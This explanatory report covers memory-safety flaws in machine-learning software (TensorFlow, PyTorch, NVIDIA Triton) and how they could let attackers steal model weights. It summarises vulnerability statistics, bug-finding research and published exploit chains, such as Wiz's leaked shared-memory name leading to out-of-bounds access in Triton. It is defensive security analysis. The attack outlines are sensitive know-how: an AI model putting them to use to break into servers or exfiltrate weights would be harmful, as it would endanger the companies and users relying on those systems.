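# Memory-unsafe code in machine learning infrastructure and the security of model weights

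## Memory safety, model weights and the software between them

Developers use C, C++ and CUDA C++ (NVIDIA's version of C++ for programming its graphics processors, or GPUs) to write most of the performance-critical software that trains and serves AI models. These languages leave memory safety to the programmer. A program is memory-safe if it can read and write only the memory that belongs to the object it is using, and only while that object exists. Code in a language that does not enforce this is called memory-unsafe, and a mistake in it can let an outsider crash the program, read its data or, in the worst case, take it over.

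At a frontier AI company, the most valuable thing such a program handles is usually the model. An attacker who takes over a machine running the model may be close to having a copy. How close depends on which program has the flaw, what that program can access, and what separates the machine from the outside world.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that make it up. Training adjusts them, using a very large body of data, until the model's outputs are good. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files, suitable hardware and fairly ordinary software can run the model. For the largest models, the files take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how AI companies could protect their weights.

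Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. These models are now old, but the difference in cost is why a thief would rather copy weights than train a model. The thief would also need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, though RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

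Nobody can undo the theft. A company that loses a password can change it, but a copy of the weights keeps working without the company's servers. There is no account to close, and the filters and monitoring that the developer put around the model do not come with the files. The thief can also pass the copy on. Leading models have already escaped in this way: RAND cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, though it treats only one of the two leaks as a clear case. (In both cases the public accounts point to people with approved access, not to a software flaw.)

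Weights are a definite set of files, which gives the defender some advantages. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and which someone can give away in a short conversation. Weights are too big to give away in conversation, but they are stored in several places at once.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes where data is kept in an AI data centre. Long-term copies are in storage, much of it on large networked systems and some on fast local disks. During training, the weights are in GPU memory, where the processors update them. The cluster frequently saves checkpoints, which are snapshots it can restart from after a failure. Hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes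 hourly, so operators need checkpoints, and a long training run leaves many of them behind. To serve a model, software reads the weights from storage and places them in GPU memory, normally passing them through host memory (the ordinary memory attached to a machine's main processor). The GPU then reads them again for each token it produces.

Encrypting the files on disk therefore protects only one of these places. The GPU does arithmetic on the weights, so they have to exist unencrypted somewhere while the model runs. RAND also warns that the security team may not know about backups, leftover checkpoints and copies that researchers meant to be temporary.

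### Out-of-bounds access and use-after-free

A memory error is a breach of memory safety. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a joint guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, illustrates this with a list of ten items. If a program tries to read item 11 or item −1, and neither the developer nor the language prevents it, the program may get data from some other list.

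An out-of-bounds access is a read or write outside the memory set aside for an object. An out-of-bounds read can expose data. An out-of-bounds write, also called a buffer overflow, can change data, and the damage depends on what is overwritten. That may be an unimportant number, or it may be what MITRE's *CWE-787*, the standard catalogue entry for out-of-bounds writes, calls control data, such as a return address. A return address records where the program should continue once the current function finishes. An attacker who can overwrite it can influence which instructions the processor runs next.

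The other main error, called use-after-free, is one of timing. Programs reserve blocks of memory and release them after use, but part of a program may still have the address of a released block and use it. By then, as MITRE's *CWE-416* explains, the program may have assigned the same memory to something else. Suppose a server reserves a block for a user's answer and releases it when the user disconnects. If another part of the server has not registered the disconnection, it may keep writing the answer into memory that now holds a different user's request. The consequences range from a crash to leaked data to an attacker running code.

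The memory errors that matter most here are out-of-bounds access and use-after-free. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), also lists releasing the same block of memory twice, using a variable before giving it a value, and races, in which the result depends on which of two parts of a program gets to the data first.

Memory-safe languages, such as Python, Java, Go, Swift and Rust, prevent most of these mistakes with checks that run partly when the program is compiled and partly while it runs. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (June 2025) called such languages the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of flaw. But most safe languages let a programmer switch the checks off for particular tasks, and they can call libraries written in C or C++. The NSA sees some benefit even there, since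 reviewers know which parts of the code to examine most closely. Machine learning relies unusually heavily on such libraries. A Python program that runs a model does almost none of the arithmetic in Python; it calls native code, meaning compiled machine code, usually from C or C++. MITRE's warning that a safe language's interface to native code may still overflow applies to nearly every such program.

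### A worked example: a tensor larger than its file

Model files store weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and a header at the front of the file typically gives each tensor's dimensions. Suppose a header declares a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each. Its size should be

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes.

But the file holds only 1,000,000 bytes of data. Perhaps a download broke off, or perhaps someone made the file that way on purpose.

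A loader that doesn't check sizes reads the 1,000,000 bytes into a block of memory, calculates the tensor's size from the header, and copies that many bytes from the block. After the first 1,000,000 bytes, the copy continues past the end of the block for another 32,554,432 bytes, through memory that is used for something else or not in use. If the copy succeeds, about 97 percent of the new tensor consists of whatever that memory contained.

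The out-of-bounds read often fails. An operating system allocates memory in pages, and when a program touches an address with no page behind it, the processor raises a fault and the operating system ends the program. If the neighbouring memory does exist, the tensor may fill with fragments of other users' requests, passwords or another model's weights. This leaks data only if the attacker can see the result, for instance because the service returns numbers calculated from the tensor. A loader can also make the opposite mistake, allocating a block to match the smaller figure and then copying data into it according to the larger one. This causes an out-of-bounds write, which is generally more dangerous.

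A loader with a bounds check compares the size of a copy with the data available before copying. If the copy requires 33,554,432 bytes and only 1,000,000 are available, the loader rejects the file with an error message, without leaking or changing anything in memory.

In C++, the programmer has to remember to make this comparison wherever a size comes from outside, and get the arithmetic right. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a multiplication whose result is too large can wrap around to a small number, which then passes the check. MITRE lists a case in a font library where a wraparound made a buffer too small and led to an out-of-bounds write. A memory-safe language checks each memory access automatically. If the programmer's arithmetic is wrong, the program stops instead of reading past the end of the buffer, though users may lose the service for a while.

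The NSA acknowledges that checking every array access can slow a program considerably. The check barely slows the loader, because one comparison covers the whole tensor. Code that checks each number separately would make 16,777,216 comparisons for this tensor alone, unless the compiler can show that most of them are unnecessary. This is one reason engineers accept checks far more readily in software that reads files than in the innermost loops of GPU code.

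### The layers of the software stack

Several layers of software sit between a user and the weights. The table lists the usual languages, but every row has exceptions.

| Layer | Usual language | What reaches it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Python application | Python | Prompts, uploaded files, documents fetched to answer a question |
| Inference server | C++, or Python with native parts | Network requests, images, audio and video, messages from other machines |
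| Framework | C++ beneath a Python interface | Model files, the sizes and contents of tensors |
| GPU kernels | CUDA C++ | Tensors and their dimensions |
| Driver | C and C++ | Calls from every program that uses the GPU |
| Firmware | Mostly C, some assembly | Commands from the driver, updates, management traffic |

When a user sends a photograph and a question about it, the request first reaches a gateway, which checks the user's identity and routes the request. A Python application adds instructions to the question and may fetch relevant documents. Whichever layer decodes the compressed photograph into rows of pixels usually calls a native library to do it. Image and video formats are complicated, with many lengths and dimensions that the sender controls, so decoders are a likely place for the kind of error in the tensor example.

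The inference server loads the model and answers requests with its outputs. It collects requests from many users into batches, tracks the memory each request needs, and passes the work to a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework also reads model files, which often come from strangers. Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents involving malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. A company that runs only its own models is less exposed to this risk, although its researchers may well download other people's models for comparison.

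The framework does its heavy arithmetic by launching GPU kernels, which are small programs that run across thousands of threads on a graphics processor and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. An attacker normally cannot send anything to a GPU kernel directly, but the length of a prompt or the size of an image can determine the dimensions it works with. The driver, which passes work from programs to the GPU, runs partly inside the operating system with high privileges. When several customers share a machine, the driver takes calls from all of them.

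Firmware, the software built into hardware, runs beneath the operating system and can survive its reinstallation. Guo and Tomlinson single out the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that administrators use to monitor and restart a server remotely, and list memory exploits among its known problems.

Large models also run across many machines, which constantly exchange data. For speed, data centres use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write agreed regions of another's memory with little involvement from the other's operating system. Programmers often trust messages from inside the cluster, and an attacker who has taken over one machine can exploit that trust.

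In 2024, RAND judged that CUDA, TensorFlow and PyTorch were unlikely to be secure because they had such sprawling dependencies or were so flexible. This was an expert judgement, and RAND acknowledged that real-world examples of attacks on AI infrastructure were still scarce. It also covered security flaws of every kind, so it does not show how many come from memory-unsafe code.

### From a flaw to stolen weights

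For a memory error to end in the theft of a model, five things have to happen:

1. An attacker's input reaches the flaw.
2. The input corrupts memory.
3. The attacker's code runs.
4. The process in which it runs can read the weights.
5. The weights leave the building.

As a rule of thumb, most memory errors cause nothing worse than a crash, though neither the NSA nor MITRE gives a figure. A stray access often hits an address with no memory behind it, which ends the program. Even when the address is valid, the attacker needs to control what the program writes and where. According to the NSA, attackers usually feed a program large numbers of odd inputs, a technique called fuzzing, until one causes a crash, and then study the code to find out what a more carefully made input could do. Many crashes turn out to have no further use to the attacker. An attacker who can repeat a crash can keep a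 service offline, but can't obtain the weights that way.

Operating systems and compilers make it harder for an attacker to turn memory corruption into running code. Data execution prevention marks memory that holds data so that the processor will not run it as instructions. Address space layout randomisation moves the parts of a program to new addresses each time it starts, so that the attacker does not know where they are. CISA and its partners report that attackers can get around the first defence by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, and around the second by using another flaw to reveal the addresses. An out-of-bounds read that looks harmless by itself may therefore make an out-of-bounds write usable. According to the NSA, these defences lower the odds of success without ruling it out, and MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high for both out-of-bounds writes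 and use-after-free. It would be a mistake to dismiss a flaw because the first report of it describes only a crash.

Once the attacker's code runs, it generally has the permissions of the program it took over. The inference server process that runs the model has to be able to read the weights, so an attacker inside it can read them too. A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, would protect the rest of the machine but not the model. However, developers can run an image decoder as a separate process with no access to the model files or the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the decoder needs another flaw to get out of that process. RAND applies a similar standard when it rates attacks. It counts running code as a success if that brings the attacker nearer to the weights, but not if the code runs on a random company device with no useful permissions.

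Finally, the attacker has to move the files out. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second, and about nine days at ten megabits per second. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of outgoing traffic. This defence works the same way whatever flaw let the attacker in.

Not every theft would follow these five steps. Some flaws let an attacker read a program's memory without running any code in that program. For example, if a GPU's memory is not properly cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Other flaws let an attacker run code without corrupting memory, as with pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions for the loading program to execute. Many routes involve no software flaw. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, including bribery, stolen passwords, misconfigured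 storage and physical break-ins, and it grades protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should withstand. Memory-safe code would block only some of the 38 routes.

### CVE, CVSS and CWE

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which, according to the CVE Program, has one record for each publicly disclosed flaw. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and NIST labels scores of 9.0 and above critical. A CWE class identifies the kind of mistake behind a flaw, such as CWE-787 for an out-of-bounds write or CWE-416 for a use-after-free.

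A CVSS score does not measure how close a flaw brings an attacker to a model's weights, because the people who assign it do not know where a particular company keeps them. The vulnerability classes are also less uniform than they look. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that the institute adds classes and any missing scores to entries in its own database, but gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the federal government uses, and software it considers critical. An entry for a machine learning library outside those groups may contain only the information supplied by whoever reported the flaw.

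## How many recorded flaws are memory errors: TensorFlow's record

Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that memory errors make up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigns a CVE each year. Chromium's *Memory safety*, a page by the developers of the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the same share. People who argue for memory-safe languages often quote the two figures together, but Microsoft and Chromium counted different things, and neither counted machine learning software. TensorFlow has the longest public record of security flaws of any machine learning framework, and its record is rather different.

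### What the 70 percent figures count

Microsoft's figure covers vulnerabilities of any severity that the company fixed and gave a CVE. The Australian Cyber Security Centre dates the underlying CVEs to 2006–2018. Chromium's developers looked only at bugs of high or critical severity, counting 912 since 2015 in the Stable channel, the version that ordinary users run. Half of the memory errors among them were use-after-free bugs.

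Both figures describe code written largely in C and C++, so they do not give the share of memory errors in software generally. Google (2024) states this limit explicitly, estimating that memory errors make up about 70 percent of severe vulnerabilities "in memory-unsafe codebases". Google also estimates that 75 percent of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits (attacks on a flaw before the software's maker has a fix) are memory errors. That figure is more relevant to defenders because it counts flaws that attackers used, although it includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

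Microsoft's share has since fallen from 70 percent in 2016 to 50 percent, according to a guide that CISA and the NSA released in June 2025, as reported in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025) and by CPO Magazine. On Android the share has fallen much further, as Google has moved new code to Rust. The share can also fall because people find more flaws of other kinds, so a lower share does not necessarily mean fewer memory errors.

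### What TensorFlow's advisories describe

Google's TensorFlow is also largely C++ underneath. From the figures above, one might expect memory errors to make up at least half of its recorded flaws. TensorFlow's maintainers have published a list of security advisories that begins in 2018, and a later copy adds entries for 2023.

| Year | Numbered advisories |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 34 |
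| 2021 | 200 |
| 2022 | 170 |
| 2023 | at least 20 |

Most of the early entries describe errors in code that reads files, including an out-of-bounds read in the BMP parser, another in the code that reads checkpoints, and a null pointer error in the GIF parser. From 2020 onwards, most entries are about operations, the functions (such as convolution or matrix multiplication) from which a model is built.

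There seems to be no published breakdown of the whole list by CWE class. But each advisory's title usually indicates the kind of mistake, so a count of the titles in three batches gives an idea of the mix. The first batch is the 108 advisories from May 2021 that affect versions before 2.5.0. The second is the 59 from 2022 that affect versions up to 2.10.0. The third is the first 20 of 2023. Titles that mention two kinds of mistake count once, in the first row that fits.

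| Mistake or symptom in the title | May 2021 (108) | 2022 (59) | 2023 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access or buffer overflow | 31 | 3 | 4 |
| Null pointer | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Failed assertion | 14 | 37 | 0 |
| Division by zero or similar arithmetic fault | 32 | 1 | 5 |
| Segmentation fault, cause not given | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Other | 16 | 2 | 2 |

Most of these rows do not describe the kind of memory error that matters for stealing weights. TensorFlow's C++ code has many assertions, which are conditions the programmer expects to hold, written with a macro called CHECK. When one is false, the program stops before it can read or write the wrong memory. A division by zero also usually ends the program without corrupting anything. Rewriting TensorFlow in Rust would not by itself remove either problem, because a Rust program would normally stop at the same point.

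People disagree about whether null pointer errors count as memory errors. A null pointer holds the address zero, which programs use to mean "nothing here". Operating systems normally keep that part of memory empty, so a program that tries to use that address crashes. A segmentation fault, the crash that follows an invalid memory access, may be caused by a null pointer or by a far more dangerous out-of-bounds write.

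These choices can triple the number of memory errors counted among the 20 advisories from 2023. A strict count gives five: the four out-of-bounds accesses and one case of releasing the same memory twice, which is in the "other" row. Adding the null pointers, the unexplained segmentation faults and an integer overflow brings the total to fifteen. CWE classes would not settle the question, because the public catalogue lists one TensorFlow segmentation fault from November 2022 under CWE-20 (improper input validation) and another from the same month under CWE-476 (null pointer dereference).

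Only four of the more than 400 titles in the list mention use-after-free, a clearly smaller share than in Chromium's. This is probably because the two programs do different kinds of work. A browser creates and destroys large numbers of objects while a web page's scripts are still referring to them, so it has many chances to free one too early. A tensor operation mostly calculates sizes and positions in arrays, and errors in that arithmetic lead to out-of-bounds access.

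### Advisories that could lead to more than a crash

Nobody seems to have published a total for these either. Arch Linux, a Linux distribution, sorts flaws by their likely outcome. Its bulletin *AVG-1962* rates a run of entries from the May 2021 batch as low severity, with denial of service as the outcome. Arch Linux lists a wider range of outcomes for flaws that TensorFlow's developers fixed later that year. It rates an out-of-bounds read as high severity because it could disclose information, and lists arbitrary code execution as the outcome of two other flaws.

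The descriptions of those two flaws sound harmless. In one, several operations do not validate the shapes of their tensors. In the other, TensorFlow does not properly validate saved files that an attacker may have altered. "Missing validation" is common in advisory titles and may mean anything from a crash to a takeover. Counting only titles with "overflow" or "out of bounds" would therefore miss some of the worst entries.

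Three flaws in the list have titles that explicitly refer to running an attacker's code, and none is a memory error. Two are code injections in a command-line tool for examining saved models. The third is unsafe deserialization of YAML, a text format for configuration files. Such flaws are few, but an attacker can use them without getting past the defences against memory corruption.

Radical Notion's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 CVE records since 2019, none of which is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Their absence is weak evidence at best that TensorFlow hasn't been attacked, because a company that lost data through one of its flaws might not know, or might not tell anyone. The page also counts 260 records with a public exploit, but many of these exploits may be short test programs that crash TensorFlow, since people who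 report a bug normally attach one.

### Fuzzing campaigns and the unit of counting

The number of advisories rose from 34 in 2020 to 200 in 2021 because people searched harder for flaws. The code is very unlikely to have become six times worse in a year. Of the 108 advisories in the May 2021 batch, 100 came from two groups, the X-Team at the Chinese technology company Baidu and the Aivul Team at the security company Qihoo 360. In the 2022 batch, at least 24 of the 59 came from two researchers in one laboratory at Brown University.

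TensorFlow suits this kind of search because it has many operations, each of which accepts tensors of various shapes and types, and a fuzzer can work through them one after another. If the programmers forgot the same sort of check in 30 operations, the search yields 30 crashes. Eight consecutive advisories from 2022 have identical titles apart from the name of the operation, and all eight came from the same person at Brown.

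The people who write the advisories decide whether 30 crashes become 30 CVEs or one, and TensorFlow's maintainers have done it both ways. The May 2021 batch has at least seven entries for division by zero in convolutions, each for a different operation or a different route to the error. A single advisory from later that year covers division by zero in "most convolution operators".

The search method affects which kinds of flaws are found as well as how many. A fuzzer that looks for crashes finds failed assertions as readily as buffer overflows, and it may miss an out-of-bounds read that returns wrong numbers without crashing the program. This probably explains much of the difference between the first two columns of the table. That difference does not show that TensorFlow's developers had nearly eliminated out-of-bounds access by 2022.

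Databases also distort the record. The site that counts 432 TensorFlow records has a second page for the same software, listed under the name of Python's package index. That page, Radical Notion's *PyPI tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, shows 234 records instead of 432, an average CVSS score of 4.8 instead of 6.0, and no records with a public exploit instead of 260.

Large companies' counts have similar problems, which may get worse as AI systems find more bugs. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) reported that Microsoft had provided patches for 360 browser vulnerabilities so far that month, about ten times the usual monthly number. The increase led Microsoft to stop listing Chromium's CVEs individually in its security guide. A share calculated from that guide will therefore differ before and after the change, even if the software stays the same.

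### TensorFlow's policy that models are programs

TensorFlow's maintainers also have to decide which bugs count as vulnerabilities. They start from the principle that a model is a program. A saved TensorFlow model contains a graph of operations for the framework to carry out, and some operations can read and write files or send data over the network. By November 2019, TensorFlow's security policy already stated that models "are programs, and need to be treated as such from a security perspective".

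The maintainers reasonably conclude that if an attacker can persuade someone to load a malicious model, a buffer overflow in one of TensorFlow's operations adds little, because the attacker can already do harm with TensorFlow's ordinary features. Under TensorFlow's current policy, running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and users who need to do it should use a sandbox. Memory corruption in an operation counts as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. The maintainers ask anyone who reports such a bug to demonstrate an exploit against a model that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published.

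Many of the advisories from 2021 and 2022 would be hard to justify under this rule, because they describe what happens when someone calls an operation directly with invalid arguments, which a benign model may never do. The maintainers therefore probably adopted the stricter wording, or began to enforce it, after the large batches. The later record is consistent with this but does not prove it. An April 2024 report of an arithmetic crash in a TensorFlow pooling operation has the status "informative" on huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs, although five of the first 20 advisories of 2023 are for the same general kind of fault. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* has no year heading later than 2024.

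The maintainers of llama.cpp, a C++ program for running language models, made a similar decision in January 2026. They accepted a proposal by ngxson (2026), in *security*, to narrow the range of bugs they consider vulnerabilities.

For a company that runs only its own models, TensorFlow's rule matches the danger fairly well. Outsiders can send the company a prompt or a picture but cannot replace the model, so the flaws that matter are those an input can trigger. The policy lists the input formats that the maintainers consider safe to accept from strangers, including PNG, BMP and GIF images, and recommends a sandbox for other formats, such as video. But one of the four use-after-free advisories is for the PNG decoder, and a 2023 advisory is for a segmentation fault when TensorFlow opens a GIF with several frames. These few advisories deserve more attention from such a company than the hundreds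 about individual operations.

The policy also excludes some dangers unrelated to memory errors. TensorFlow includes a server for communication between machines in a cluster. For speed, it does not check who is connecting, and it executes any graph it receives, so anyone with access to the network can use it to run code with the permissions of the account that started it. The maintainers document this as intended behaviour and tell users to keep the server on a trusted internal network, so it does not count as a vulnerability. An attacker already inside the cluster might find the server more useful than any buffer overflow in the list, and fixing every memory error in TensorFlow would not remove this danger.

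CVSS scores depend on the same assumptions about what an attacker can reach. The catalogue gives an out-of-bounds write from the May 2021 batch a score of 2.5. CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-25664* (2023), an entry from Croatia's national incident response team, gives a score of 9.8 to another operation's buffer overflow in the heap (the memory a program reserves as it runs), on the assumption that an attacker can reach it over the network without logging in. That operation calculates gradients for a pooling layer, which a program does in training and would rarely do at a stranger's request. An August 2021 entry in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, rates an out-of-bounds read in TensorFlow as needing local access. Each score may be defensible, but together they do not form a consistent scale.

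### One set of bugs, three shares

An invented example shows how much the method of counting can matter. Suppose a framework has 20 CVEs. Eight are out-of-bounds accesses, four of them severe. A user's input can reach only one of the eight, which is in the image decoder, and the other seven require the attacker to supply the model. Seven more CVEs are failed assertions that a fuzzer found, two of which a user can trigger with an unusual input. Four are divisions by zero. The last is a command injection in the request handler, which is severe and which a user's input can reach.

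| Kind of bug | All CVEs | High severity only | Reachable from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Failed assertion | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Division by zero | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Command injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Share of memory errors | 40 percent | 80 percent | 25 percent |

All three shares are correct. Microsoft's 70 percent resembles the first column and Chromium's figure resembles the second, so comparing Chromium's figure with a count of all TensorFlow's advisories does not show that TensorFlow has fewer memory errors. The third column is the most relevant to an outsider trying to steal weights, but it depends on how each company has set up its systems.

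The first column could change too, depending on how the maintainers group flaws into CVEs. If the seven failed assertions all came from one missing check in shared code, and the maintainers issued one CVE for it, the total would fall to 14 and the share of memory errors would rise to 57 percent.

### PyTorch and the bugs without CVEs

PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, has far fewer CVEs, but this is weak evidence that its code is safer, because it has the same structure and the same kinds of bug. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in EmbeddingBag, an operation that looks up and combines rows of a table. The documentation says how many dimensions the inputs may have, but the C++ code failed to check. A user reported a crash in this operation in 2023 as an ordinary GitHub issue. Many of TensorFlow's 2021 advisories are for similar missing checks.

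Yang and colleagues built PHOENIX, a system that looks for bugs that arise between languages. It uses static analysis, which means examining source code without running it. The Python layer of a framework may guarantee that a tensor has a certain shape, for example, and the C++ or CUDA layer may rely on that guarantee without checking it. A tool that reads only one layer cannot detect the mismatch, because the guarantee is in the Python code and the code that relies on it is in the other layer.

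The system starts from 56 descriptions of mistakes, 40 from past PyTorch bug fixes and 16 from CWE classes, including out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free. A language model (GPT-5.4) summarises each one as a general pattern and picks a name to search for in PyTorch's code. The system retrieves the matching functions, and the model writes a structured record of how a tensor passes from one piece of code to another, with its shape, type, memory layout and the checks that apply to it. Finally, the model looks in the record for a property that one piece of code assumes and the other does not guarantee. The researchers ran each description ten times because the model's answers vary.

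PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, of which the researchers judged 31 to be real, previously unknown bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the bugs and had accepted 20 of the researchers' patches by the time of the paper. Two conventional tools found only one real bug in the same code. Bandit, which checks Python, found it while raising 172 alarms, and the Clang Static Analyzer, which checks C++ and CUDA, raised 218 alarms and found none. When PHOENIX ran without the step that retrieves the actual code, the language model tended to invent plausible connections, and 26 of its 43 alarms were false.

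Some of the 31 are memory errors or close to it. In code that lets several GPUs share memory, a missing pair of parentheses caused the limit in a bounds check to be multiplied by the number of processes instead of divided by it. The limit was therefore too high by the square of that number, or 64 times too high with eight processes, and the check could let through an access beyond the end of the buffer. In another case, the CPU code for a pooling operation left one dimension out of an address calculation. The program could then read from the wrong part of a tensor and produce incorrect gradients without crashing, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes tends to miss such bugs.

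But the 31 are not a count of vulnerabilities, because the researchers' categories also include inefficient algorithms and incorrect diagnostic information, and they report confirmed bugs and merged patches rather than CVEs. They tested only PyTorch, and most of the descriptions that guided the search came from PyTorch's history, so the system may perform worse on other frameworks.

The comparison with fuzzing may be the most useful result for interpreting a vulnerability count. Yang and colleagues ran TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, two fuzzers that use language models to write test programs, and together these found 20 distinct bugs. Only one of them was among the 31 that PHOENIX found. The three systems found 50 bugs in total, and because their findings overlapped so little, PyTorch probably has many more bugs that none of them would find.

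## Inference servers: NVIDIA Triton and vLLM

An attacker who takes over an inference server can usually read the model's weights. Researchers have found serious memory errors in two widely used open-source servers, NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server and vLLM, which serves large language models. NVIDIA wrote Triton largely in C++, while vLLM's developers wrote most of their server in Python, which is memory-safe.

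NVIDIA's server is unrelated to the Triton programming language, which OpenAI released for writing GPU kernels. The shared name causes some confusion, especially because vLLM uses the language for some of its kernels. The CVEs listed under "Triton Inference Server" concern only NVIDIA's server.

Triton can run models from PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks. It sends each request to a component called a backend, which handles a particular kind of model. The Python backend is among the most popular, and several other backends depend on it. Despite its name, its core is written in C++, according to *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz. This core passes requests to a second process, which loads the model and runs its Python code. The two processes exchange data through shared memory, which both can read and write, because copying large tensors between them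 would be slower.

### Stack allocations in Triton's HTTP code

On 4 August 2025, NVIDIA published a bulletin on 17 flaws in Triton. Two of them, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, have a CVSS score of 9.8. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes how an engineer in their first month at the security company found both during a training exercise. The engineer ran Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, and it flagged several places where Triton reserved memory on the stack.

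The stack is where a program keeps the temporary data and return addresses of the functions it is running. It is fairly small, and alloca, the C function Triton used to reserve space there, gives no error when the space runs out. Triton's HTTP code stored each incoming request in one or more pieces and reserved some stack space for each piece. An ordinary request occupies one piece, but HTTP gives the sender some influence over how a request is split up and sets no upper limit on the number of parts. With enough pieces, the reservation extended past the end of the stack.

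The same pattern occurred in the code for at least eight kinds of request, including ordinary inference requests. By default, Triton does not require a login for most of these, so anyone who could connect to the server could reach the flaw.

The engineer could crash the server reliably. To find out whether an attacker could do more, they wrote a program that sent many variations of the request, recorded the processor's state after each crash and restarted the server. Some crashes suggested partial control over memory, but none led to running code. Trail of Bits still calls code execution "a realistic outcome", citing Wiz's work on Triton. That work is weak support because it used different flaws in a different part of the server. The score of 9.8 is based on the worst outcome, but the published evidence demonstrates only a crash.

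NVIDIA's engineers fixed the flaws by moving the data to the heap, which has much more room. They used a standard C++ container that signals an error when it cannot get enough memory, and Triton now returns an error message when that happens. They also added tests to catch the same mistake in future. The repaired code is still C++. A Rust programmer would probably have used a heap container from the start, since Rust's standard library has no equivalent of alloca.

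At least one of the two bugs had been in Triton for over five years. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for November describes another stack overflow, which an attacker could cause by sending very large requests.

### Wiz's chain: a leaked name and a missing check

Wiz reported three flaws in the Python backend that an attacker could combine to take over a server without logging in. Only the last of the attack's three stages involves a memory error.

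The attack started with an error message that the backend sent to the client when it could not handle a certain kind of request. The message included the internal name of the backend's shared memory region, which was supposed to stay private because any program that has it can request access to the region.

Triton also lets a client running on the same machine put its input tensors in its own shared memory region and give Triton the region's name, which avoids sending the data over the network. Triton did not check that the region belonged to the client, so an attacker with the leaked name of the backend's private region could register that region and use ordinary inference requests to read and change its contents.

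The private region contains messages between the backend's two processes and pointers (stored memory addresses). The C++ code trusted these values, so an attacker who altered them could make the backend access memory outside the region. Wiz describes several ways to use that access to run code but withholds the details.

NVIDIA assigned CVE-2025-23320 to the error message, CVE-2025-23319 to an out-of-bounds write and CVE-2025-23334 to an out-of-bounds read. Counted by CWE class, these are two memory errors and one information leak. The leaked name would have been of little use if there had been an ownership check, but NVIDIA did not give the missing check its own entry in August. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September lists a flaw that looks closely related. It lets an attacker corrupt memory by finding and accessing the Python backend's shared region, and NVIDIA classified it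 as a failure of access control.

Rewriting the backend in Rust would not have fixed the error message or added the missing check of who owns the shared memory region. That check would have broken the exploit chain in any language. Rust would have made the last stage of the attack harder, but how much harder depends on the design. Its compiler cannot verify what another process will write into shared memory, so programmers normally have to switch off some of its checks to use such a region. Wiz also mentions that an attacker might use forged messages to exploit the program's logic without corrupting memory.

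The severity ratings are a poor guide here. Kovacs's SecurityWeek article, *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*, lists two of the three flaws as high severity and the third as medium. The Trail of Bits flaws were rated critical, even though Wiz got considerably further towards taking over the server.

Wiz lists model theft first among the possible consequences, ahead of intercepting users' data, manipulating the model's answers and attacking other machines on the network. It does not report that anyone has stolen a model this way.

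### Triton at Pwn2Own Berlin

Wiz sent its report to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025. That day, other researchers were attacking Triton in public at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which the Zero Day Initiative pays for working exploits of up-to-date software. It was the first Pwn2Own with a category for AI software, and six teams tried to exploit Triton over three days.

Qrious Secure won the full $30,000 prize with a chain of four bugs, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day Two Results* (2025). Four other teams had working exploits but received only $15,000 each because NVIDIA already knew about the bugs they used. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day One Results* (2025) lists Viettel Cyber Security among them, and Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) adds FPT NightWolf. Summaries of the first two days by thenote.app name the other two as Summoning Team and FuzzingLabs.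 The Zero Day Initiative reports that the sixth team, STAR Labs, could not get its exploit working in time.

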